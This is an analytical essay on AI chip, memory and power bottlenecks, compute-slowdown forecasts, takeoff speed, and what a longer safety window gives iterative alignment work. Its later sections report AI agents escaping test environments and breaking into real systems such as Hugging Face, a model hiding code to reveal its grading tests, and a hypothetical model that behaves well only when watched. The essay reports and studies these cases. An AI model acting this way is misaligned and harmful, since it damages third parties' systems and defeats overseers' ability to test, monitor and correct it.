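SK Hynix told investors on 28 October that its high-bandwidth memory and DRAM (the ordinary working memory of computers) were effectively sold out through 2029, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029*. The company's head of high-bandwidth memory sales said customers were asking for more than twice what it could supply, The Tribune's *SK hynix sells out AI memory chips through 2029* reported.

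"Effectively sold out" includes volumes that customers are still negotiating. Signed long-term contracts cover a little over half of SK Hynix's capacity for 2027 and 2028. The company also benefits when investors expect a long shortage, and its shares rose almost 11% that day. But 14 large customers have signed contracts, some lasting five years, and the company kept 80% of its quarterly revenue as operating profit (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). A memory maker probably couldn't earn that much without a severe shortage.

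SK Hynix expects the memory shortage to last through 2030 and blames complex manufacturing and how long factories take to set up. If that is right, even factories started today will not end the shortage for about four years. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron can do much to shorten it. Their quickest option is to make less memory for phones and personal computers, but that frees only a limited amount of capacity. They have plenty of money to build factories, but building too many could create a glut, which investors were already worried about before these results. Long contracts shift some of that risk to buyers.

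### Packaging

TSMC's main packaging method for AI chips is CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). Wei said in July that capacity was so tight it was limiting his customers' growth. He welcomed a rival method from Intel, since chips that Intel packages can still use TSMC's wafers. In October he said demand still exceeded supply despite large yearly expansions.

Packaging is probably the easiest of these shortages to relieve. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs?* cites unnamed supply-chain sources as saying that TSMC's monthly CoWoS capacity will exceed 130,000 units in 2026 and 200,000 in 2027. TSMC has not confirmed those figures, which would mean growth of about half in a year. Packaging also costs much less to expand than advanced chip production. Packaging, testing, mask-making and some smaller items together take 10% to 20% of TSMC's capital budget, while advanced chip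 production takes 70% to 80%. Intel and specialist packaging firms can also add capacity.

Cheap components can also be bottlenecks. Wei said in July that there were shortages of chip-testing machines and of the power-management chips that AI data centres need in large numbers. Factories make those chips with technology about two decades old.

### Electricity and grid connections

The evidence on power is mixed. According to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, TSMC's management argued in January that the main bottleneck for AI was its own wafers and not electricity, because the big cloud companies had planned their power supply five or six years earlier. TSMC later sent teams to the United States to check on data-centre construction and power, and Wei said in October that the feedback was very positive. TSMC has good reason to check carefully, since it doesn't want its chips to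 go unused, but much of that feedback presumably came from customers who want more chips.

ServerNews' *TSMC направляет «разведчиков» в США*, which relays reporting by The Register, cites a June report that construction had begun on only half of the US data centres due to open in 2026. A typical data centre takes one to two years to build, so most sites where work had not begun by June will open late. The article also mentions resistance to connecting a large Oracle data centre in Wisconsin to the grid.

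These accounts don't necessarily conflict, because power shortages are local. If a site in Wisconsin has no grid connection, its owner may be able to send the chips to a site that has one. Power limits total compute only when such alternatives run out, although it can constrain a particular company much sooner.

Epoch AI estimates that a very large power plant takes two to three years to build, and notes that the largest US plants have taken two to six. Build times for data centres vary even more. xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, whereas Meta's much larger Hyperion will probably take four or five years. AI companies can shorten the wait by building their own generators, and grid operators and regulators can shorten it by approving connections and permits sooner. Governments therefore have more direct control over power and data centres than over chips or memory.

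### Growth that comes from taking a larger share

The supply of AI chips can grow when factories devote a larger share of their output to AI or when companies build more factories. Until recently, much of the growth came from AI's rising share of output. Individual AI companies increased their hardware spending three- or fourfold a year, while the world's capacity to make advanced chips grew far more slowly. When AI used roughly a fifth of TSMC's volume, one informal estimate was that AI would need more than 100% of that volume by 2027 if trends continued.

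Suppose AI's use of wafers triples every year while total wafer output grows by 14%. AI's share of output then grows about 2.6-fold a year, so it rises from a fifth to 100% in about 20 months. After that, AI's wafer supply can grow only as fast as total output, so its growth drops from 200% a year to 14%. The supply of compute would grow somewhat faster, since newer chips get more computation out of each wafer.

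TSMC doesn't publish the share of its wafers that goes to AI. Its high-performance computing category brought in 68% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and smartphones another 21%, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ*. That category is broader than AI, and revenue is a poor measure of volume because newer chips cost more. But even if AI made up only half of the category, taking over all of TSMC's other business would triple AI's supply only once, which equals about one more year of growth at the old rate. It would also leave TSMC no capacity to make smartphone chips.

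Other ways of getting more from existing factories also run out. According to leaks that Xataka cites, the share of 2nm chips that work rose from about 60% in March 2025 to nearly 90% now. That yields about 50% more working chips from the same wafers, but even perfect production would add only another 11%. A single AI company can keep growing after the industry as a whole has stopped, by buying chips that others already own. The same informal estimate allows for a one-time gain of up to tenfold from such deals and mergers, equal to about two more years of tripling.

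Factory construction has also sped up. The 14% figure is the trade association SEMI's projection for worldwide capacity at 7nm and newer. An analyst on TSMC's July call cited company plans to grow 3nm and 5nm capacity by about 25% a year from 2022 to 2027, and 2nm capacity by about 70% a year from 2026 to 2028. Wei answered that the plans were now bigger. In October he said 2nm capacity would more than double in 2027, but the base is small, since 2nm chips bring in only 8% of revenue. Growth from new factories will probably be well above 14% for the next few years, but is unlikely to reach the threefold rate that AI companies are used to.

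### Why each expansion may take longer than the last

Epoch argues that lead times get longer as AI companies grow, because larger purchases depend on slower kinds of construction.

| Company's investment in compute | What it requires | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
| About $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
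| $10–30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| About $30 billion | Significantly upgrading a fab | About 2 years |
| About $300 billion | Building a new leading-edge fab | 4–5 years |

Epoch's best guess is that every tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the lead time. Investors are unlikely to commit a trillion dollars all at once. Epoch expects them to pay for one expansion, see whether its products make money, and then decide on the next. If each expansion takes longer, investors wait longer to find out whether its products make money.

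Epoch estimates that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Accounting for longer lead times, Epoch expects the cluster around 2035.

Epoch's date, which implies a five-year delay, makes sense if each 2.2-fold increase takes longer than the one before. The first takes a year, and by the time the stock has grown tenfold, a single increase takes two years. Adding up these times for growth from $15 billion to a trillion gives a date in late 2035. Adding just one year per tenfold increase would move the date only to about 2032, because that growth takes fewer than two tenfold increases.

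The forecast therefore depends on companies waiting for one expansion to pay off before they start the next, and in 2026 many are not waiting. Memory buyers are signing contracts for up to five years, and TSMC is building nearly 20 factories at once. If this continues, the delay could be closer to two years than five. But buyers could become cautious again if AI revenue disappoints, and then Epoch's account would fit better. Epoch is also unsure of its main number, the lead time added per tenfold increase. Near the end of the same analysis, it gives eight months and says four is plausible. In the calculation above, eight months would put the trillion-dollar cluster in early 2034, and four months in mid-2032.

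Epoch expects longer lead times to slow AI progress, but they limit a company's total stock of compute more directly than the size of its training runs. Epoch thinks leading AI companies could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another one or two years by giving training a larger share of their chips. That share can't keep growing forever, and raising it leaves less compute for experiments. If experiments are the bottleneck in AI research, a company that does this may get a bigger model now but make discoveries more slowly later.

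### How far AI could speed up chip-making

All these lead times assume that people do most of the work. An engineer who develops AI for a chip factory has estimated how fast advanced chip capacity would grow if AI could do all office work at ten times human speed and capable humanoid robots were also available. Over the next two to three years, it would grow by only about 17% or 18% a year, up from 14%. After three years, the world would have roughly 10% more capacity than otherwise. The engineer admits that the figure is a guess.

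A chip wafer can take months to pass through thousands of processing steps, and a change at one step can cause defects hundreds of steps later. Engineers can't predict these defects reliably, so they have to make real wafers, study the failures and try again. This trial and error has taken one to two years for a new process. AI could analyse each batch much faster, but it would still have to wait for the next one. Lithography machines take 12 to 18 months to arrive, and their makers depend on specialised suppliers whose output is also hard to increase. Robots would help little inside the most advanced factories, which already run automatically apart from maintenance and repairs.

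Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect much faster growth once robots can build factories, mines and more robots. Part of their disagreement with the engineer is about timing. The engineer is looking at the next two or three years, when even excellent robots would be few. The faster growth depends on a large robot workforce, which someone would first have to build. Epoch also thinks robots and better project planning could shorten lead times, but calls this very speculative.

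The two sides also differ on how much can happen in parallel. Concrete takes about a month to harden regardless of the builders' skill, but they can pour a hundred foundations in that month. If robots could expand the whole supply chain, including lithography suppliers, and increase the number of factories tenfold every three years, capacity would more than double each year even if each factory took as long to build as it does now. The physical delays the engineer cites would slow the start of that growth but not rule it out.

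The engineer starts from a projected growth rate and estimates how far better engineering would raise it. TSMC already plans to grow much faster than that projected rate because customers want more chips and will pay for them. AI that could do all office work would presumably make chips far more valuable, and the estimate leaves out the extra investment this would attract. The estimate is therefore more convincing as a warning that new capacity will take years to arrive than as a limit on how much companies will eventually build. The engineer would change their mind if, for example, ASML roughly tripled its yearly output of extreme-ultraviolet machines within two years.

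## How much time a hardware limit would add

Epoch forecast a five-year delay in when a company could own a trillion-dollar cluster. Turning that into a delay in AI progress requires a measure of what AI can do and a model of how that depends on compute. The most developed attempt uses the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, at which an AI system is expected to succeed at a stated rate. A system with a 50% time horizon of two hours should complete about half of the two-hour tasks it tries. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and put OpenAI's o3 model at around 110 minutes.

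### The compute-slowdown forecast

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what would happen to this trend if compute grew more slowly. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, A is algorithmic efficiency, C is training compute and E is the compute used for experiments. In the first equation, the horizon depends on effective training compute. The second is the equation Chan and colleagues use for software progress, except that research effort consists of experimental compute alone. β again represents the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and λ represents the payoff from extra effort.

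If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, the second equation implies that algorithms eventually improve at λ/β times that rate. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that training and experiments keep constant shares of total compute. Effective compute then grows at (1 + λ/β) times the rate of total compute. The last step is from effective compute to the horizon. Both compute and horizons grew exponentially at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which in this model can happen only if F is a power law, meaning that every doubling of effective compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor. The result is simple:

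growth rate of the time horizon = constant × growth rate of compute

Slower compute growth slows AI progress in two ways, because training runs and the number of experiments both grow more slowly. If the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the horizon halves too. Halving a growth rate here means halving the number of doublings a year, so fourfold annual growth becomes twofold.

Whitfill and colleagues tested the power law on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family use nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. On logarithmic scales, a single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after a correction for models with an inefficient balance of size and training data. The largest models gained somewhat less than a straight line predicts. The sample is small, and they do not treat the test as decisive.

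For future compute, the forecast uses OpenAI's spending projection, reported by The Information in September 2025. On that path, compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028, then more slowly. AI reaches a 50% horizon of one month, meaning it succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person about 167 working hours, in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it reaches the one-month horizon seven years later than the trend suggests. This delay is longer because a system's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon, so more of the progress to one month has to happen after compute growth slows. Diminishing returns to larger models would lengthen the delays. In a variant of the forecast that includes them, AI reaches even a one-week horizon seven years late instead of two.

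### The missing researchers

The second equation has no term for researchers, so in the model a million AI researchers would add nothing to progress. Whitfill and colleagues state this assumption and say that their model stops applying once a software-driven explosion begins. The forecast therefore estimates the delay if compute is the bottleneck, and it is not evidence against such an explosion.

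They also tried a version that includes labour, in which halving the growth of compute cuts the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. But the labour in this version is human staff, which grew 1.6-fold a year at OpenAI. If the effective research workforce, including AI, instead grew tenfold a year while compute had been growing 3.5-fold, the same formula would give a cut of 26% with a labour weight of two-thirds, or 37% with a weight of one-third. Scarce compute would still slow progress, but from a faster starting pace.

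A survey in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* also counts against the strict assumption. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 30% of their team's compute and 40% of its headcount. If only compute mattered, they would have no reason to give up any of it for agents. The answers are guesses about a short period, but they suggest that labour and compute both matter.

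### How the forecast fared in 2026

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In April 2025, o3's horizon was 110 minutes. If it had doubled every seven months from then, it would have reached 40 hours in November 2027, 14 months after GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026.

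OpenAI has also raised its spending plans since the projection that Whitfill and colleagues used, which would delay the slowdown or make it milder. They didn't expect the slowdown until about 2028, so events in 2026 can't refute the prediction that slower compute growth means slower progress. Those events do test whether horizons and compute keep growing in a fixed ratio, but how to interpret the result depends on the reason for the faster growth.

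Inputs may have grown faster too. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. If so, the fixed ratio may still hold. Companies may also have moved compute into reinforcement learning, which had used very little of it before. That would give a large but temporary boost, since reinforcement learning's share of compute can't keep multiplying. METR's assessment of Anthropic instead attributes most of the acceleration to AI assistance, which the model leaves out. The assessment reports no clear bottlenecks, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of them.

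The forecast of 2033 now looks far too late. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, AI will reach one-month tasks around April 2027, before the projected slowdown begins, so the slowdown would not delay that milestone. It would start to cause delays at around one-year tasks, which the same trend reaches in mid-2028.

The new trend has its own problems. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. The model had, for example, hidden code in its submissions that would reveal the tests used to grade them. Changing the set of tasks can also shift the results, although most stayed within the old margins of error when METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a new set in January. A more serious problem is that the benchmark favours tasks with checkable answers. Faisal reports that models still fell short of people on work that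 requires judgement, as much of research does.

### From hours to a month

The time a slowdown adds depends heavily on how far AI still has to go. Going from a horizon of 16 hours, the most that METR's earlier set of tasks could measure reliably, to 167 hours takes about 3.4 doublings, or 13.5 months at four months per doubling. If compute grows half as fast and horizon growth slows in proportion, each doubling takes eight months and the total is 27 months, a delay of 13.5 months.

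| Starting point | Doublings to 167 hours | Months at today's pace | Months with half the compute growth | Months added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (GPT-6 Astra, 50% success) | 2.1 | 8 | 16.5 | 8 |
| 16 hours (limit of the earlier tasks, 50% success) | 3.4 | 13.5 | 27 | 13.5 |
| 4 hours (Claude Mythos Preview, 80% success) | 5.4 | 21.5 | 43 | 21.5 |
| 2.5 hours (OpenAI's own research tasks, about 50% success) | 6.1 | 24 | 48.5 | 24 |

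The last row is a rough reading of OpenAI's internal data. From March to October 2026, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on those that would take four to eight hours. The rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that runs finished models.

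At an 80% success rate, the gap between benchmark and workplace time horizons is even wider. Naam estimates a real-world horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, while extrapolating from benchmarks gives many hours. Part of the gap exists because METR times skilled people who are new to the task, whereas a company's researchers already know their own code. Naam estimates that this explains up to a factor of ten, but the gaps are larger than a factor of thirty. If the workplace figures are the better guide to when AI can automate research, a compute slowdown would come early in the process and could add years.

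A deeper slowdown would add more time. If compute has been tripling every year and its growth falls to 50% a year, horizons would take 37 months to climb from 16 to 167 hours. The starting pace matters just as much. If horizons went back to doubling every seven months for other reasons and compute growth then halved, the same climb would take almost four years.

### Why a loop through factories can't run away

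In many mathematical models of an intelligence explosion, capability becomes infinite by a certain date. If r stays at 1.2, for example, the doublings shorten so quickly that an infinite number of them would take less than eight times as long as the first. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field literally expects this. But many expect progress to follow such a curve for a while, and he shows that this would be harder to achieve than the equations suggest.

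Those equations treat feedback as continuous, but it comes in rounds. Each round lasts one generation time, and an improved system contributes nothing until its round is complete. If every generation takes at least some fixed minimum time, only finitely many fit into any given period. Each adds a finite amount of capability, so the total stays finite however large the improvements are.

Ord proves that capability becomes infinite in finite time only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the improvements add up to an infinite one. Generation times of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on meet the first condition because they add up to 1. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink too slowly, so their sum has no limit. If the generation times shrink fast enough, even a fixed improvement per generation is enough for capability to become infinite in finite time.

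Ord illustrates this with an example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI takes over the work of making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, until speed becomes infinite after four years. If no doubling can take less than three months, the first four still take three years and nine months, but after that speed doubles every three months, or grows 16-fold a year. That is extremely fast, but the growth rate no longer rises.

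The minimum length of a feedback loop varies widely. Ord's examples range from seconds for an agent rewriting the software around itself, to months for a better way of training models, to decades for a successor to extreme-ultraviolet lithography. If new chip technology needs at least two years to reach volume production, a loop that depends on it can complete at most two rounds in five years, however many AI engineers work on it. A company can build many factories at once, but none of them can use technology that the previous round has not yet produced.

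Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a related result from a different model. He defines a number, similar to the reproduction number of a disease, that compares how much a gain in AI capability raises later research productivity with how fast research gets harder. When the number is above 1, gains grow from one development cycle to the next. If the number is 2 and research is very fast, a gain can double at most about once per cycle, so the shortest doubling time is about six months with a six-month cycle and two years with a two-year cycle. More research can't reduce that time unless it shortens the cycle.

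Neither result makes a software-driven takeoff slow, because software loops don't include a manufacturing step. Slow factory loops limit a takeoff only if the software loop needs new hardware to continue. Ord warns that even steady progress at ten times today's pace would be dangerous, with a decade's worth of advances every year.

### When a capability exists and when it can run at scale

A developer may know how to build an AI system well before it has the hardware to use it widely, but forecasts often give a single date for both. Burtsev separates the two dates with a quantity called physical headroom, which is the compute available when software first reaches a given level, divided by the compute needed to run AI at that level. A headroom of 2 means there is twice as much compute as needed, while a value below 1 means that use at that level is delayed until there is enough compute.

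In his example, software reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad human-level ability, after about 13 years. It reaches superintelligence, far beyond that level, almost 12 years later. Superintelligence needs 100 times as much compute as AGI, and available compute grows by about 28% a year. His formulas then give these delays:

| Headroom when software reaches AGI | Delay before AGI can run | Delay before superintelligence can run |
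|---|---|---|
| 8 | None | None |
| 2 | None | About 4 years |
| 0.75 | About 1 year | About 8 years |

These numbers are illustrations, and Burtsev has no data for estimating most of them. In his software-only scenarios, the time between AGI and superintelligence ranges from about five months to 72 years, the latter with no feedback. The more useful result is that the faster software improves, the more of the remaining wait is due to hardware. With a headroom of 8, hardware causes no delay in the example because it has almost 12 years to catch up. But if software makes the same step in five months, superintelligence can't run until about ten years after AGI.

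In Burtsev's analysis, compute also grows far more slowly than it has recently at AI companies. If it tripled every year, the ten-year wait would fall to just over two years. Better algorithms could shorten the wait further by reducing the hundredfold requirement.

In the model, each capability either can or can't run, but in practice a company could run a few copies first. If each copy of a new system needed 10,000 chips, a company with a million chips could run at most 100. That might be enough to break into a well-defended network, but not to replace a large workforce. Running these copies would also leave fewer chips for experiments. Burtsev's example assumes that a hardware shortage delays only the use of AI, not research. If research slowed too, the later software milestones would also be delayed.

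### Three scenarios

The safety window starts when AI systems are capable enough that researchers can learn something about dangerous systems by studying them, and it ends when dangerous systems arrive. Nobody knows how much progress separates those two points. Suppose it is a thousandfold increase in effective compute, about the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If effective compute kept growing at its recent rate of tenfold a year, the window would last three years.

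Suppose also that hardware and software each contribute half of that rate, or half an order of magnitude a year. In all three scenarios below, the growth rate of hardware halves, but what happens to software differs.

| Scenario | Software progress compared with today | Safety window | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software-driven | 10 times as fast | About 7 months | AI researchers can make rapid progress with little extra compute |
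| Partly limited | 3 times as fast | About 21 months | AI speeds up research, but experiments soon limit the gain |
| Strongly limited | Half as fast | About 6 years | Research is limited by compute, so software slows with hardware |

In the software-driven scenario, the hardware slowdown adds only about ten days, because hardware contributed so little of the progress. The window would be longer than seven months if software took time to reach ten times today's pace, and shorter if it kept accelerating. Some forecasters expect a window of this length soon. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, as now expecting an intelligence explosion in 2027. It also reports that even among people who worry about such risks, most expect the extreme ones in a few years. thezvi's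 *Quickly, There’s No Time* puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

The partly limited scenario is closest to what METR measured at Anthropic, where the overall pace rose to 1.9 times the old one. If hardware growth held steady, software progress must have almost tripled. The scenario is then roughly what would happen if AI's contribution stopped growing now and hardware slowed down. This may overstate AI's contribution, since Naam argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. In this scenario, the hardware slowdown directly adds two to three months. Scarce compute also keeps software progress at three times today's pace instead of ten times, which adds more than a year.

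In the strongly limited scenario, which follows the model of Whitfill and colleagues, the slowdown doubles the window from three years to six. If compute grew by only 50% a year, the window would be more than eight years. For this to happen, the speed-up of 2026 would have to fade, perhaps because it came from a burst of spending or from easy improvements that AI has now used up. This is possible, but each further month of fast progress without a matching rise in compute would make it less likely.

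A takeoff could also switch scenarios partway through. If a developer in the partly limited scenario learned after a year how to get reliable results from much smaller experiments, software progress might jump to ten times today's pace. The rest of the window would then take about three months instead of nine.

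## What more time does for safety work done by trial and correction

The value of a safety window of seven months or six years depends on the work people do in it. Much of it is iterative safety work, in which researchers study how an existing AI system fails, change the system or its safeguards, and test again before the next, more capable system arrives. This requires systems capable enough to fail in ways researchers can learn from, but not yet capable enough to do irreversible harm.

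The argument that a slower takeoff is safer has five premises:

- Capability levels lie further apart in time.
- Each level teaches researchers something about the next.
- The lessons carry over, so a correction that works at one level still helps at higher ones.
- Developers use the extra time to make corrections.
- Rivals and people who want to misuse AI gain less from the extra time than safety does.

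Extra time helps little if lessons don't carry over, and it could be harmful if rivals and misusers gain more from it than safety researchers do.

The value of extra time also depends on when it comes. According to *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it, so it would be worth giving up some of the earlier time to get more of the later. Ten years ago nobody could study how AI agents misbehave on week-long tasks, because no such agents existed. A hardware limit that slows progress during takeoff would add time when researchers have the most to study.

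### More months between levels

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano is the best-known defender of a gradual takeoff. According to *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, he thinks each advance will probably raise capabilities only a little, and several developers will adopt it and put it to wide economic use before the next one builds on it. People would then see many intermediate systems at work.

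Gradual progress can still be very fast. By one common definition, a takeoff is slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano expects AI to go from having a large impact to transforming the world beyond recognition in years rather than decades, and he sees a real chance that it takes only months. On this view, there would be a series of intermediate systems, but researchers might not have much time to study each one.

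A hardware limit would add time, but it would not guarantee more intermediate systems. Suppose a company's training compute doubles every year. It could train a new model every three months, each with about 19% more compute than the last. Or it could wait two years for a large data centre to open and then train one model with four times as much. The average pace is the same, but the second path skips seven intermediate models that researchers could have studied. Scarcity could encourage either approach. The largest sites take longest to build, which favours big steps, but a company waiting for chips has good reason to keep improving the models it already has.

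### What one level can teach about the next

Christiano's essay responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects sharp jumps in capability and a rapid catastrophe if alignment fails. Yudkowsky argues that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, meaning the first time they build a system that could overpower humanity. Christiano agrees, but he thinks Yudkowsky often treats this as if it meant that nobody can learn from failures before then, which is a much stronger claim. Researchers can already test and improve their work by studying small-scale models of alignment failures. They can also measure their methods for understanding the inside of a network against standards that those methods don't yet meet.

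He also argues that training works against systems that hide their abilities. Developers constantly train AI to do impressive things, so a system that held back would lose out to one that didn't. Before any system can design, say, molecular machines, people will have seen another do something slightly less impressive.

The opposing case comes from John Wentworth. In Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), he grants that trial and correction works well in most technical fields, and expects humanity to survive if it works for AI alignment. But it works only if people can see what went wrong, and he describes several ways in which they might not:

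- **Correction can hide the problem.** If a software company pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages, they will write programs that fail silently. Wentworth thinks a standard training method, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns from the ratings, has the same effect. It removes the faults that raters notice and favours the ones they overlook.
- **Nobody may ask the right question.** An AI might design a cheap fusion generator that works perfectly and is also easy to turn into a bomb. Tests of the generator would never reveal this unless someone thought to check.
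- **Feedback may come too late.** Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and its harm to people became clear only after decades of use on a large scale.
- **The goal may be hard to measure.** Trial and error can show which arguments persuade a voter, but not whether they helped the voter make a good decision.

More time helps with some of these problems but not others. It helps most clearly when feedback is slow, since a harm that takes a year to appear will show up in a three-year window but not in a seven-month one. It also gives more people a chance to ask awkward questions. But more time does not fix a bad measure of success, and if developers keep training away the faults they can see, more rounds may leave the remaining faults better hidden.

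Getting advice from AI may not solve this either. Wentworth imagines a medieval lord whose enemy is making gunpowder. If one AI adviser warned him of an explosion and another described a harmless ritual, he wouldn't know enough to tell which was right. Christiano replies to such arguments that checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field. He is probably right about most research, where researchers can see whether a proposed correction improves test results. But Wentworth's example is about deciding what to test for, which is harder to check.

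Wentworth lists fast takeoff as one of several reasons trial and correction might fail. A hardware limit would remove only that reason. So extra time matters most if trial and correction can solve alignment but needs more rounds than a fast takeoff allows. It matters less if the problem is easy enough to solve in a short window, or so hard that even a longer one doesn't help.

Events in 2026 give some support to both men. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The earliest took place in April and went unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter to the company from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress. Anthropic began reviewing its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In a later assessment, Anthropic acknowledged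 that its audits before release had not warned of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for these behaviours, including a hacking exercise with no legitimate solution.

As Christiano would expect, a serious failure appeared in systems that were not yet capable of causing a catastrophe, and it led to better tests. The records that revealed it had existed for months, but Anthropic searched them only after another company's announcement, and researchers could not learn from the failure until then.

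Ordinary human mistakes can last even longer. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap, from May 2025 to April 2026, when the company's existing filters did not cover these chats.

### Failures that appear only at higher levels

The hardest case for trial and correction is a system that behaves well because it expects people to catch it if it doesn't. Such a system might act against its developers only if its chance of success were above 90%. Suppose that chance rises over five capability levels from 1% to 10%, 40%, 80% and 95%. The system would pass every test at the first four levels and act against its developers at the fifth, even though its abilities had grown gradually. A slower takeoff would give the developers a longer record of good behaviour, and they might relax their safeguards because of it.

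Christiano's argument that training exposes hidden abilities doesn't cover this case well, because a system can do impressive work at every level of ability and still wait for a better opportunity to misbehave. His more relevant reply is that researchers can study this kind of deception before it becomes dangerous. For example, they could train a weak model to behave well only when it expects to be checked, then test whether their methods expose it. Success on many such models would give researchers some reason to trust the methods on a stronger one. This evidence would not be conclusive, because a model trained to deceive may differ from one that developed deception unprompted.

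Intermediate systems might also give themselves away by mistake. If each round of testing carries a 5% chance that a system misjudges its opportunity and reveals what it would do, the chance of seeing this at least once is 19% over four rounds and 68% over 22. A slower takeoff helps by allowing more rounds, but developers must interpret the mistake correctly. If they merely train the system until the mistake stops, they may have taught it to judge better when to act.

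Even without deception, a test result may depend on what the system believes about its situation. The letter from Casar's office quotes Anthropic's account of one incident, in which the Mythos 5 model recognised that its action would be a real attack if its environment were real, but concluded that it was still in a simulation. That belief led to bad behaviour. A system that behaved well only when it thought it was being tested would be worse, because its good results would be weak evidence of how it behaves in use.

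Less dramatic corrections may also fail to last. Anthropic has used Claude as an automated researcher to develop methods for correcting alignment failures. The results were encouraging, but *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* lists several limits. The failures were narrower than those in real products, and some failures are too rare or too new for anyone to have built a test for them. Anthropic also didn't check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, which is a serious gap because developers train every new system much further.

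Christiano expected that by the time AI could double the pace of AI research, it could also greatly speed up alignment research. By METR's estimate, AI can now roughly double the pace of AI research at Anthropic. The evidence that it can also greatly speed up alignment research consists of early results like those of this experiment. But Anthropic reports that as models advance, it gets harder to monitor them and to stop them from cheating in training, and Chan and colleagues note that recent generations have become harder to oversee.

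Carry-over might improve if developers could first make a system reliably accept correction. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) examines whether careful iteration could turn a moderately powerful system that accepts correction in situations like those in its training into one that accepts it everywhere. If so, later mistakes would be easier to repair. But the paper also argues that trying to build a superintelligence of this kind would be reckless and would probably fail.

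### What the pauses of 2026 achieved

Christiano is more worried about institutions than about the science. Companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to solve it before it is too late. A gradual takeoff could make this worse. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* contrasts it with the first atomic bomb test and CERN's particle collider, where a sudden danger had a clear threshold that people could examine beforehand. If risk rises slowly, researchers may take each small step without careful evaluation because no single step looks decisive. The paper acknowledges that a few historical examples are weak evidence for this.

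In the summer and autumn of 2026, the two companies stopped some of their work. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They also broke into four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI halted research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then checked workloads one at a time before letting each resume. It said that meeting the new standards had caused great cost and delays to its research.

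OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a two-week pause in some training of its newest models. The company used the pause to improve isolation, network controls and monitoring, and to strengthen alignment training. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August, about seven weeks after the attack began. It also moved safety checks earlier in development and now requires stronger evidence that a model is aligned.

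Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests and some riskier training environments for several weeks. It described its response in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August. The changes included real-time monitoring, better-isolated test environments and stricter controls on training, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026). ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that the company also moved 150 product engineers to security work.

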